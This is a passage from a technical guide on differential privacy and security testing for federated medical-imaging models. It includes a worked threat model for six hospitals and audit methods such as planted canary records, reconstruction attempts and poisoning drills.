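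Training works the same way once it includes noise. Let $M$ be the training procedure, $D$ and $D'$ two datasets that differ by one record, and $S$ any set of possible results. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$, adding or removing one record can't make any result more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. In the survey, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3, so $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 2,981 at $\varepsilon = 8$. Analysts usually set $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records.

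The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever people later do with the result, as long as they don't go back to the data. Privacy loss also adds up predictably. Every training step on the same patients uses some of the budget, so 200 rounds use more than 20.

### Clipping and noise

The standard training method, DP-SGD, changes an ordinary training step as follows:

1. Pick a batch at random, giving every record the same chance.
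2. Compute a separate gradient for each record.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit $C$ until its length is $C$.
4. Add up the gradients, then add random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to every entry.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the weights.

Clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Without clipping, an unusual scan could produce a gradient too large for the noise to hide. A program called an accountant calculates $\varepsilon$ from the noise multiplier $\sigma$, the share of records in each batch and the number of steps.

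For a given $\sigma$ and $C$, the noise in step 4 is the same for a batch of 50 records as for one of 3,000, but after the division it is 60 times smaller for the larger batch. A small hospital can't fix this just by using larger batches, because each patient would then appear in more of them and the budget would run out sooner.

### Who adds the noise

Suppose that hiding one patient requires noise with a standard deviation of 6 on the sum of six hospitals' updates.

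| Who adds noise | Amount | Noise left in the average | Whom a patient must trust, besides their own hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aggregator | 6, once | 1.0 | The aggregator, which sees the exact updates |
| Each hospital by itself | 6 each | 2.45 | Nobody |
| The hospitals jointly, under secure aggregation | 2.45 each | 1.0 | Enough other hospitals to add their share, and the protocol |

Independent noise partly cancels out, so if six hospitals each add noise with a standard deviation of 6, the noise has a standard deviation of 6 × √6 = 14.7 in the sum, or 2.45 in the average. If each hospital adds only 2.45, the sum has the required 6, but each update has too little noise to be safe on its own, so secure aggregation has to hide the individual updates.

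*Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2026) adds noise at the aggregator because this gives better accuracy, but acknowledges that some federations have no aggregator they can trust. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), noise added at the hospitals markedly reduced performance and made training unstable at strict budgets. Adaptive noise performed 5 to 7 percentage points better than fixed noise at the same budget.

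*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes combining noise with secure aggregation as a way to match the accuracy achieved when the aggregator adds the noise, without fully trusting the server. In *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis*, Brannvall, Svensson and colleagues (2025) report that this combination gave a significantly better trade-off in experiments on four public datasets. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends using secure aggregation to expose less to the server, and adding differential privacy when a project needs a formal guarantee.

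The joint method is vulnerable to dishonest members in a small federation. If one hospital adds no noise, the noise in the sum falls from 6 to 5.5. If five hospitals collude, they can subtract their own noise, leaving the sixth protected by only 2.45. Having each hospital add 2.68 would cover one dishonest member and raise the noise in the average only from 1.0 to 1.1. Covering five would require each hospital to add the full 6, as it would without the joint method.

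A privacy budget means little unless the threat model specifies who adds the noise. If the aggregator adds it, ε = 1 limits what an insurer can learn from the published model but does not protect against an aggregator employee who reads the updates before the noise is added. Cyffers warns that researchers who compete for a small ε are tempted to assume more trust than they should.

### Image, patient or site

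The definition protects whatever "one record" means. If it means one image, a patient with several images gets a weaker guarantee. For a patient with two, let $D_1$ be the dataset without the first image and $D_2$ the dataset without either. Applying the definition twice gives

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]+\delta\le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

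By the same reasoning, a patient with $k$ images has a privacy budget of $k\varepsilon$ and a larger $\delta$. With five images and ε = 1, the budget is 5 and $\delta$ is about 86 times its value for one image. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) gives a simpler but looser formula for the patient's $\delta$, $k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta$.

*P3SGD* (2019), on tissue images, avoids the problem by defining neighbouring datasets as ones that differ by all of a single patient's images. Training then has to limit each patient's total contribution. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) describes the trade-off in setting that limit: a high limit requires enough noise to hide the few patients who contribute many images, but a low one discards data. In a federation, a patient treated at two hospitals also counts once at each, so if both hospitals add their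 own noise for ε = 1, that patient's total budget is 2.

Site-level differential privacy hides facts about a whole hospital, such as its case mix. *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging* (2023) shows that a site-level guarantee also covers everything smaller within the site, including individual patients. A patient-level guarantee protects the site as a whole much more weakly. For a hospital with 1,000 patients, a patient-level budget of 1 becomes a site-level budget of 1,000.

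### From ε to a guess about one patient

Suppose an adversary thinks it equally likely that a patient was or wasn't in the training data, and then sees the model. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds, 1 to 1, by how much more likely that model is with the patient than without. If $\delta$ is zero, that factor is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The adversary's new probability $p$ therefore satisfies

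$$\frac{p}{1-p}\le e^{\varepsilon},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) gives the version that includes $\delta$, which barely changes these figures. An insurer that starts with a 1% suspicion could raise it to at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 96.8% at ε = 8.

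Real training at ε = 8 rarely comes close to letting an attacker identify members with the near-certainty that the formula seems to allow. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines an image model trained with ε = 8 and $\delta$ = 10⁻⁵. Those two values alone would allow an attack that wrongly flags 10% of non-members to detect over 99.9% of members. An exact analysis of the same training puts the limit at 61%.

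Researchers have several ways to state a guarantee. The pure form has no $\delta$, and the approximate form is the one defined above. The Rényi and zero-concentrated forms make it easier to add up many steps. Gomez and colleagues prefer the Gaussian form, which pictures the results with and without a patient as two bell curves and reports the distance $\mu$ between their centres in standard deviations. If $F$ is the share of non-members that an attack wrongly flags, the share of members it detects is at most

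$$T=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(F)+\mu\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The table applies this formula to the values of $\mu$ that they list for Gaussian noise at $\delta$ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | μ | Best guess at even odds, from ε alone | Best guess at even odds, from μ | Members detected at 0.1% false positives, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 73% | 55% | 0.2% |
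| 2 | 0.50 | 88% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 98% | 68% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 80% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 99.995% | 84% | 13.8% |

These limits apply even to an adversary who knows every other record in the training data. They also show that ε values are hard to compare when $\delta$ differs, since ε = 8 at $\delta$ = 10⁻⁹ is slightly more private than ε = 6 at $\delta$ = 10⁻⁵. The Gaussian form fits DP-SGD well when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. Outside that range, the consortium should check the fit with a privacy accountant.

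### Three adversaries and three datasets

Most hospitals fear an adversary who knows much less than differential privacy theory assumes. *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) compares the risk of reconstruction under three sets of assumptions about the adversary.

| Adversary | What they have | How the study measures the risk |
|---|---|---|
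| Worst case | The model, the settings and the data, including the target image, which they only have to match to a gradient | A mathematical upper limit |
| Relaxed | The same control, but without knowing the target beforehand; their reconstruction method either works perfectly or fails | A mathematical upper limit |
| Realistic | The model and the settings, but no patient data | The success of a known attack |

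The "realistic" adversary is still a malicious aggregator. It uses the added-layer attack described earlier and makes the hospital train on one image at a time. Ziller and colleagues counted an image as reconstructed if its structural similarity to the original exceeded 0.8.

The models were trained from scratch on three datasets. RadImageNet is a large set of radiology images, which the model classifies. HAM10000 has 10,015 pictures of skin lesions, and the model decides which need immediate treatment. For MSD Liver, the model outlines the liver and any tumours in scans. The RadImageNet and HAM10000 scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The MSD Liver scores are Dice scores, which measure how well the model's outline overlaps the correct one.

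| Dataset and budget | Score | Worst case | Relaxed | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, ε = 1 | 64.95 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| ε = 8 | 68.75 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| ε = 32 | 69.99 | 13.18% | 3.96% | 0% |
| ε = 10¹² | 70.83 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No privacy | 71.83 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000, ε = 1 | 15.60 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| ε = 8 | 37.48 | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| ε = 20 | 42.83 | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
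| ε = 10⁹ | 51.98 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No privacy | 51.66 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver, ε = 1 | liver 42.84, tumour 0.96 | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| ε = 8 | liver 74.71, tumour 3.01 | 17.96% | 3.68% | 0% |
| ε = 20 | liver 79.06, tumour 5.55 | 74.24% | 27.37% | 0% |
| ε = 10⁹ | liver 91.20, tumour 29.73 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No privacy | liver 91.58, tumour 28.38 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Whether ε = 8 is a suitable budget depends on the dataset. A consortium with as much data as RadImageNet could reasonably choose it, because its model's score would fall by about three points and even the worst-case adversary would have a 0.04% chance of reconstruction. With the same budget, the tumour model's score falls from 28.38 to 3.01, and the worst-case risk of reconstruction is still 18%.

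Changing only the assumed adversary can affect the risk as much as changing the noise. For HAM10000 at ε = 20, the risk falls from 22.30% to 0.78% if the attacker doesn't already know the target image.

The guarantees apply to individual images. RadImageNet's creators say some patients contributed several images, but Ziller and colleagues had no record of which images belonged together, so some patients have weaker protection than the table suggests. The scores and the risks also come from different noise levels at the same ε. The risk columns assume the adversary has changed the training settings in its favour, and the models in the score column generally had more noise.

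### Is it negligent to train without noise?

Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. At the enormous budgets, the known attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while the loss of accuracy was statistically undetectable on the two smaller datasets and one point on RadImageNet. A hospital that would otherwise have no protection therefore gives up very little accuracy by adding this much noise.

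But ε = 10⁹ provides no meaningful guarantee. At that budget, one patient's record can make a result $e^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ times as likely, and both mathematical limits are 100%. Patients are protected at these budgets only because one kind of attack fails. Cyffers argues that measures based on known attacks are unlikely to stay valid as machine learning develops. Ziller and colleagues also say that future attacks might do better, and warn against choosing arbitrarily high budgets.

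An overlapping team developed a better attack in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024). They used a diffusion model to clean up the noisy image that an attacker extracts from a gradient. They express signal strength as the clipping limit divided by the noise. At a ratio of 5 or below, the reconstructions were unrelated to the original image. Between 5 and about 20, they kept general features such as a person's sex, and above that they increasingly resembled the original. An attacker could also generate several reconstructions and trust the details they shared.

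On the same scale, the noise Ziller and colleagues list is equivalent to about 19 for RadImageNet at ε = 10¹², 50 for HAM10000 at ε = 10⁹ and 185 for the liver scans. The comparison is rough because the two attacks hide the image in the gradient differently, but it suggests that some of the "0%" entries would not hold against the newer attack. Schwethelm and colleagues tested chest X-rays, but with a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs, which weakened the attack. An attacker could train one on public X-rays instead.

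The threshold for success was also strict. The partly recognisable Swin-T reconstruction described earlier scored less than half of it.

Ziller and colleagues consider membership inference of very low practical relevance, since the attacker must already hold the patient's record. That may be fair for a general X-ray model, but not for one trained only on patients with HIV, where membership reveals the diagnosis. Their argument supports adding a little noise as a defence with little downside against reconstruction by a malicious aggregator. It doesn't support listing "differential privacy" in the threat model as the defence against an insurer attempting membership inference. It also goes too far to call a consortium negligent for omitting differential privacy if it already fixes its architecture, trains on large batches and checks every model it receives. With the real batch size of 3,328,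 the reconstruction attack recovered fewer than 5% of RadImageNet images even without noise.

### Pretraining and uneven losses

Newer work has reduced the diagnostic performance lost under strict privacy budgets for chest X-rays. *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of starting weights using more than 800,000 images. The training was centralised, so the results leave out any extra noise that hospitals would add if they didn't trust an aggregator. The table gives the diagnostic AUC as a percentage for two of the five test collections.

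| Starting weights | VinDr-CXR, ε below 1 | VinDr-CXR, ε from 3 to 10 | CheXpert, ε below 1 | CheXpert, ε from 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 71.4 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Unlabelled images (DINOv3) | 79.5 | 81.5 | 69.2 | 70.4 |
| Labelled chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 89.4 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.2 |
| Best model without privacy | 92.8 | 92.8 | 82.3 | 82.3 |

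The starting weights mattered far more than the privacy budget. With X-ray pretraining, even a budget below 1 lowered the score by only 3.4 points on VinDr-CXR and about five on CheXpert. The paper's text gives the gap on CheXpert and two other datasets as roughly 1.5 to 3 points, but its results show 3.5 to 5.6.

These figures weaken the case for large budgets in *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026). The paper justifies ε ≈ 13.4 on the grounds that budgets below 1 typically reduce complex risk models to guessing, and that Apple and the US Census Bureau use similar values. At ε = 13.4, an adversary who starts from even odds could guess correctly with a probability of up to 99.9998%. Small tabular datasets may well need a larger budget than X-rays do, but a value chosen by another organisation does not account for this hospital's adversary, its unit of protection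 or who adds its noise.

Pretraining can expose the patients whose X-rays produced the starting weights, because the privacy budget doesn't cover them. Cyffers criticises results that look private only because the model was pretrained on similar or identical data. The six hospitals could reasonably start from a model pretrained on a public collection if its patients' data may be used this way, but not from one trained without differential privacy on a single hospital's archive.

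Noise and clipping also affect some patients more than others. Suppose a batch has 95 common cases with gradients of length 0.5 and five rare cases with gradients of length 4, because the model still performs poorly on them. Before clipping, the rare cases supply 30% of the total length. With a clipping limit of 1, they supply under 10%, and the noise then hides more of their remaining contribution. Similarly, in the tumour results above, the model at ε = 8 could still find most of the liver but almost none of the tumours.

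Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that a private model's starting weights strongly influenced how evenly it performed across sexes and age groups, and that pretraining on X-rays kept performance most even. The consortium should therefore compare each group's accuracy with and without noise.

### Working back from an acceptable attack

Kulynych and colleagues propose setting the amount of noise according to a tolerable attack success rate, instead of choosing ε first. In their tests, this cut the noise by up to half for the same stated risk and raised one text classifier's accuracy by 18 percentage points. They advise against using the attacker's average accuracy as the target, because that can permit stronger attacks at low false-positive rates.

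For the six hospitals, the steps would be:

1. Name the adversary and what they receive. This decides who has to add the noise.
2. Choose the unit, normally all of a patient's images across all six hospitals.
3. State the tolerable attack, for example detecting at most 2% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate.
4. Have an accountant find the smallest noise that meets this limit over every planned round, including retraining.
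5. Train with that noise and measure accuracy for each hospital and patient group. If the model is no longer clinically useful, collect more data, find better starting weights or restrict who gets the model before raising the limit.
6. Record ε, δ, the unit, who adds the noise and the attack limit together. Reviewers can check the entry against NIST's guidance by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*.

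The limit in step 3 corresponds to a μ of about 1.04, or an ε between 4 and 6 at $\delta$ = 10⁻⁵. If an insurer tested 10,000 people, 100 of them members, it could expect at most two correct accusations alongside about ten false ones. If the consortium had applied that budget per image and every member had two images, μ would double. The insurer could then expect up to 15 correct accusations with the same number of false ones.

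## A complete threat model for six hospitals, and how to test it

The threat model below describes an invented case, and its costs are rough judgements. Six hospitals want a model that scores chest X-rays for 13 findings. Radiologists will still read every scan, and will use the scores only to decide which to read first. A company runs the aggregator on a rented cloud server. Training takes 50 rounds, one each night, and afterwards the consortium gives the weights to researchers who sign a licence.

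| Hospital | A | B | C | D | E (children's) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20,000 | 12,500 | 7,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Share of the total | 40% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 7% | 3% |

### Scope, assets and design

The document covers the hospitals' training computers, the company's server and software, and the released weights. It leaves out the hospitals' record systems because each hospital has a separate security plan for them.

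The assets are the patients' scans and diagnoses, whether someone was a patient, each hospital's mix of cases, and the correctness of the scores. The consortium gives the weights away, so they are not secret, but nobody should be able to alter them unnoticed.

Each hospital keeps an identical copy of a public image model, which training never changes. The federation trains only a small classifier on top of it, with about 10,000 weights. A round works as follows:

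1. Each hospital computes one gradient per patient from all of that patient's scans, clips it to a length of $C$ and adds up the results. Every patient takes part in every round, and the program stops if a hospital has fewer than 500 patients.
2. The hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of $3.16C$ to every entry, then the masks for secure aggregation.
3. It signs the masked update and sends it to the company and to the other five hospitals. All six must take part, so an outage postpones the round to the next night.
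4. The company adds up the six updates and sends out the new classifier. The masks cancel for anyone who has all six updates, so each hospital repeats the sum and rejects a classifier that doesn't match.

### Who might attack

| Adversary | Aim | Sees | Can change | Outlay | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee | Recover scans, or learn who was a patient | Masked updates, noisy sums, every shared model | Nothing | €500–€12,000 | Medium |
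| Intruder on the company's server | The same, or corrupt the model | The same | Any file the server sends out | €4,000–€12,000, plus the break-in | High: wrong scores everywhere |
| Curious hospital | Learn about another hospital's patients | Its own updates, noisy sums, every shared model | Nothing | €100–€12,000 | Low: someone had an X-ray elsewhere |
| Intruder on one hospital's training computer | Make the model miss disease | That hospital's scans, every shared model | That hospital's whole update | €4,000–€12,000, plus the break-in | High: urgent scans wait unread |
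| Export error at one hospital | None | Nothing | That hospital's labels | Nothing | High, for the same reason |
| Researcher, or anyone with a leaked copy | Learn whether a known person was a patient | The final weights | Nothing | €100–€12,000 | Low |
| Intruder in the company's release process | Copy scans from every hospital | Whatever the training program can read | The training program | Months of skilled work | Very high: 50,000 patients |

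The lowest cost estimates assume that an AI agent does the programming. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three AI models a trained clinical model, tables of patient data and step-by-step written instructions for an audit that included membership inference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, both since superseded, completed all 18 of their runs, for totals of $12 and $8 respectively. Because the models were following instructions, the result shows that carrying out a known attack has become cheap, but it is little evidence about inventing one.

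The document excludes an attack in which five hospitals pool their data against the sixth, because five separately governed institutions would have to break their contract and the law together to study one hospital's patients. It also excludes someone who taps the network, because they would see only encrypted messages of known size and timing, and the model's design is already public.

### Guarantees and remaining risks

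A curious hospital can subtract its own noise, so only the other five hospitals' noise counts towards the guarantee. Its standard deviation is √5 × 3.16$C$ = 7.07$C$ per round. Over 50 rounds, one patient can shift the total by at most 50$C$, while the noise's standard deviation grows to √50 × 7.07$C$ = 50$C$. The shift is therefore at most one standard deviation, so the $\mu$ of the previous section is 1, which corresponds to ε = 4.4 at $\delta$ = 10⁻⁵. An attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can detect at most 1.8% of members.

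| Adversary | Control | Guarantee | Remaining risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee | Masks and noise | ε = 4.4 per patient | Someone treated at two hospitals has ε = 10 | Ms Keller, data protection |
| Intruder on the server | The same, plus hospitals repeating each sum and publishing the final file's hash | ε = 4.4, whatever weights the server sends | A researcher doesn't check the hash | Mr Brandt, security |
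| Curious hospital | The other hospitals' noise | ε = 4.4 | Two hospitals pooling what they know raise ε to 5.0 | Ms Keller |
| Intruder at a hospital | Every hospital tests each new model on its own held-back scans | None | A backdoor, or a small loss of accuracy | Dr Osei, clinical lead |
| Export error | A radiologist checks 200 labels at each hospital | None | Error rates below about 1.5% | Dr Osei |
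| Researcher | Noise and a licence | ε = 4.4 | Someone treated at two hospitals has ε = 10 | Ms Keller |
| Intruder in the release process | Outside code review, and a limit of 300 kilobytes uploaded per hospital each night | None | About six small scans per hospital each night | Mr Brandt |

If five hospitals do collude, which the threat model assumes they won't, only the sixth hospital's own noise protects its patients. Up to about 20% of them would then be detectable at the same false-positive rate, instead of 1.8%.

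Poisoning is the largest accepted risk in the design. Hospital F supplies 3% of the patients, so an intruder there would have to send an update about 33 times the normal size to replace the model in one round, and the masks would hide its size. The PRoVeFL design by Kasyap and colleagues could screen the hidden updates, but it needs a second server, and this consortium has only one company. Dr Osei accepts the risk for a model that only sorts the reading list. She would have to reconsider if anyone proposed letting the model clear scans without a radiologist.

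### Changing one fact at a time

| Adversary | Two hospitals | A query service instead of released weights | A rare-disease registry instead of X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee | The sum covers fewer patients | Can also read the scans that users submit | Learning that someone took part reveals a diagnosis |
| Intruder on the server | The same | The same | The same |
| Curious hospital | Gets the other's noisy update by subtraction | No change, since it holds the weights | The same |
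| Intruder at a hospital | Controls a much larger share of the training | No change | Harmful changes look more like unusual patients |
| Export error | Affects a larger share of the labels | No change | A few wrong records matter more |
| Researcher | Fewer possible hospitals for any match | Needs an account and sees only scores | Learning that someone took part reveals a diagnosis |
| Intruder in the release process | Reaches fewer patients | Can also alter the service | The upload limit no longer helps |

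If only hospitals C and D take part, one curious hospital is enough to create the case that the original document ruled out, in which all hospitals but one work against the last. Each hospital must add the full 7.07$C$ of noise by itself, and with 12,500 patients instead of 50,000, the noise in the average is about five times larger. In their proposal for health statistics, Brannvall and colleagues similarly assume that a total over many sites identifies nobody, but that a result from one site with few patients might identify someone.

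A query service restricts only outsiders, so the noise has to stay the same. It also adds an asset that isn't in the original document, the X-rays of other people's patients that users send in for scoring.

The registry changes almost every row. Suppose it holds 50 numbers on each of 600 patients. Adding the same noise would make the average 83 times noisier and probably make the model useless. All 600 records fit into 120 kilobytes, so an altered training program could send them out in one night without reaching the upload limit. If the hospitals' shares of the patients stayed the same, every hospital would also fall below the 500-patient minimum and none could train. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) found that simple tables leak less than richer data, which helps a little.

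### Trying to reconstruct a scan

The hospitals can run the inversion attack in a rehearsal with the real software and settings. They should attack three updates: the noisy sum that the company sees, hospital F's update without noise or masks, and an update computed from one patient's data with the 500-patient rule switched off.

The attack on the single patient should succeed at least partly, because division recovers the image model's description of that scan exactly. If it fails, the attack code has a fault and the other two results are uninformative. Valadi and colleagues found such a fault in attacks on one object detector. The mismatch that guides the search varied by only about one part in ten billion, so attacks at ordinary numerical precision failed for that reason alone. A fair test also tries many attack settings, which by their estimate raises the work from about 10,000 steps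 to about 100,000.

The hospitals should check any likeness with the comparisons described earlier, such as matching it against 200 similar scans. A pass proves only that this attack, with this much computing, failed on these scans. It doesn't rule out success with a better attack or different settings. The feasibility probe can't settle the question at this image size.

### Auditing with planted records

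A planted record, which researchers call a canary, is one that the auditor makes up in order to see whether the model gives it away. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to test many of them at once:

1. Make, say, 1,000 planted records, such as X-rays with wrong labels. Flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once on the real data and the included records.
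3. Score all 1,000 records. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses.

Too many correct guesses contradict the claimed ε, because they exceed the previous section's limit of $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ for a guess at even odds. The lower bound is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lower}}=\ln\frac{p_L}{1-p_L}$$

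where $p_L$ is the lowest success probability that is still consistent with the count at 95% confidence. With 90 correct guesses out of 100, $p_L$ is 0.836 and ε is at least 1.6.

If all 100 guesses in an audit were correct, they would prove only that ε is at least 3.5, so an audit of that size could never contradict the consortium's claim of 4.4. Contradicting it would take about 250 guesses, all correct. Planting records reduced the accuracy of Steinke and colleagues' model by less than 5%, but even that loss may be too much for a clinical model, so the hospitals should plant records in a rehearsal.

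A result above 4.4 would be strong evidence that the software or the mathematics is wrong. A result below it proves much less. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, describe three programs that give no privacy at all and still pass:

- One publishes a single patient's record, chosen at random. The auditor learns nothing about the other planted records and has to guess.
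- Another publishes everything, but only on rare occasions, and a single run will probably miss them.
- The last reports only whether the number of patients with a disease is odd or even. An attacker who knows every other patient can work out the missing one, but the auditor has left too many records to chance.

The auditor should also confirm that the planted records reached the training step. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a defence filtered out about 75% of 500 mislabelled images and the measured ε fell substantially. A hospital's routine check for bad scans could accidentally remove planted records and lower the measured ε in the same way.

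Planted records don't show which real patients are exposed, so the hospitals also need to run the likelihood-ratio attack on real scans. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which attackers detected one record 99.9% of the time although the average was 4%, both at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They also found that auditors often overstate the risk by training every comparison model on a random half of one fixed pool, which makes the models too similar. This can make a true AUC of 0.76 look like 0.84. The chest X-ray audit by Askari and Golnari used random halves, so its figures may be somewhat too high.

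### Measuring ε

Before running any statistical tests, the hospitals should test the noise program directly. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) checked 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations of the promised guarantees. Their tool runs a program twice with the same random numbers, on datasets that differ by one person. It checks that the steps meant to ignore the data are identical in both runs, and that the person's data changes the input to the noise step by no more than the declared limit, which is $C$ in this design.

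The auditor can then turn attack results into a bound. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) writes it as

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lower}}=\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_L-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}_U}$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_L$ is the lowest plausible true-positive rate and $\mathrm{FPR}_U$ the highest plausible false-positive rate. A matching formula uses the attack's "not a member" answers, and the auditor keeps the larger result.

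The classifier is small enough for the hospitals to train it 2,000 times in rehearsal, half of them with one planted record. Suppose the attack flags 92 of the 1,000 runs with the record and 10 of the 1,000 without it. The raw rates give a lower bound on ε of ln(9.2) = 2.2, which falls to 1.4 with 95% confidence limits. The declared noise should produce these rates when it works perfectly, so a measured 1.4 is no reason to think the true ε is below 4.4 or to reduce the noise.

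*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets much closer to the theoretical ε by measuring how strongly each planted record shows in the noisy updates, instead of reducing that measurement to a yes or no. On small images with a theoretical ε of 8, its audit proved an ε of at least 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. The auditor has to see every noisy update, as each hospital in this consortium does.

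A rehearsal for the six hospitals could use 1,000 planted records and no patient records, with each planted record pushing a different weight by $C$ in every round. After 50 rounds, an included record has added 50$C$ to its weight. Once the auditing hospital has subtracted its own noise, the remaining noise also has a standard deviation of 50$C$. The included and excluded records should therefore differ by one standard deviation on average, give or take about 0.06. If a coding error had halved the noise, the gap would be 2 standard deviations. If one hospital had added no noise, the gap would be only 1.12, which this test could easily miss.

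A pass shows that the rehearsed program adds about the right noise, but not that every hospital runs that program in the real training run. Two findings are also reasons not to quote a low measured ε to patients or regulators. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), every method gave a bound near zero when the true privacy budget was 1, and results varied widely between runs. In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023), an older method estimated a model's ε at 0.88, but a stronger attack proved it was at least 1.82.

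### Poisoning one site on purpose

The drill uses a rehearsal copy of the federation. In each run, the security team introduces one of three faults at one hospital: swapped labels, an oversized update or scans with a small white square. It doesn't tell the other five which hospital or which round. Testing each fault at each hospital takes 18 runs. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists the usual measures, including accuracy under attack and the attack's success rate. The consortium should average the success rate over the last five of the 50 rounds, report accuracy separately for each hospital, and record how long staff take to notice the fault, stop training and restore an earlier model.

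The oversized update at hospital F matters most, because the smallest member has to scale up its update the most to take over the model. If the square changes the model's output on none of 300 test scans, the backdoor's true success rate is probably below 1%. A pass covers only those three faults and that trigger. An intruder could choose another pattern, or keep the damage within the normal variation between nights. The people being tested also know that a drill is coming at some point, which may make them more alert than usual.

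### Sending the wrong model

The last test checks whether a hospital would notice a manipulated classifier. The security team changes one number in the copy sent to hospital F, and on another night makes the same change in all six copies.

Comparing hashes catches the change at hospital F. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini and colleagues describe an attack in which the server changed only two numbers in the models of the sites it wasn't targeting. With a specially trained model at the target, the server could tell with about 99% accuracy whether a chosen picture was in a batch of up to 128. The researchers suggest that sites exchange signed hashes, or generate each round's masks partly from the model they received. *Flamingo* (2023) uses the second method, which needs no extra messages. If two sites have different models, their masks don't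 cancel and the server gets a meaningless sum.

The hospitals repeat the server's sum to detect whether it sent them all the same wrong model, which is practical for six hospitals and 10,000 weights. For larger federations, *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino, 2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that the server added correctly.

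A pass proves that every hospital received the model that the six signed updates produce. It doesn't prove that the updates were honest, that the public image model is free of backdoors, or that the training program matches the code that reviewers read.

### LeakPro and other tools

LeakPro, an open-source program for testing how much a model leaks, came out of the Swedish pilot described earlier. According to Valadi and colleagues, the two healthcare providers did not extend the pilot after the regulator's finding. AI Sweden's *Five years with Information-driven healthcare* (2025) says LeakPro followed it. Both providers joined the new project along with AstraZeneca and others, and the regulator, IMY, was in its legal reference group.

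AI Sweden's *LeakPro 1* describes the first phase, which ran from December 2023 to December 2025 on a budget of about 18 million kronor. The program tests three things:

- trained models, using membership inference and reconstruction, for attackers who have the weights or only a query service;
- federated training, using the same two kinds of attack, with either a site or the server as the adversary;
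- synthetic data, to see whether it reveals the records behind it.

The software runs on the hospital's own computers and handles tables, images and text. The six hospitals could use it for the inversion attempt and for the membership audit on real patients. The project's description doesn't mention poisoning, so the poisoning drill needs other software.

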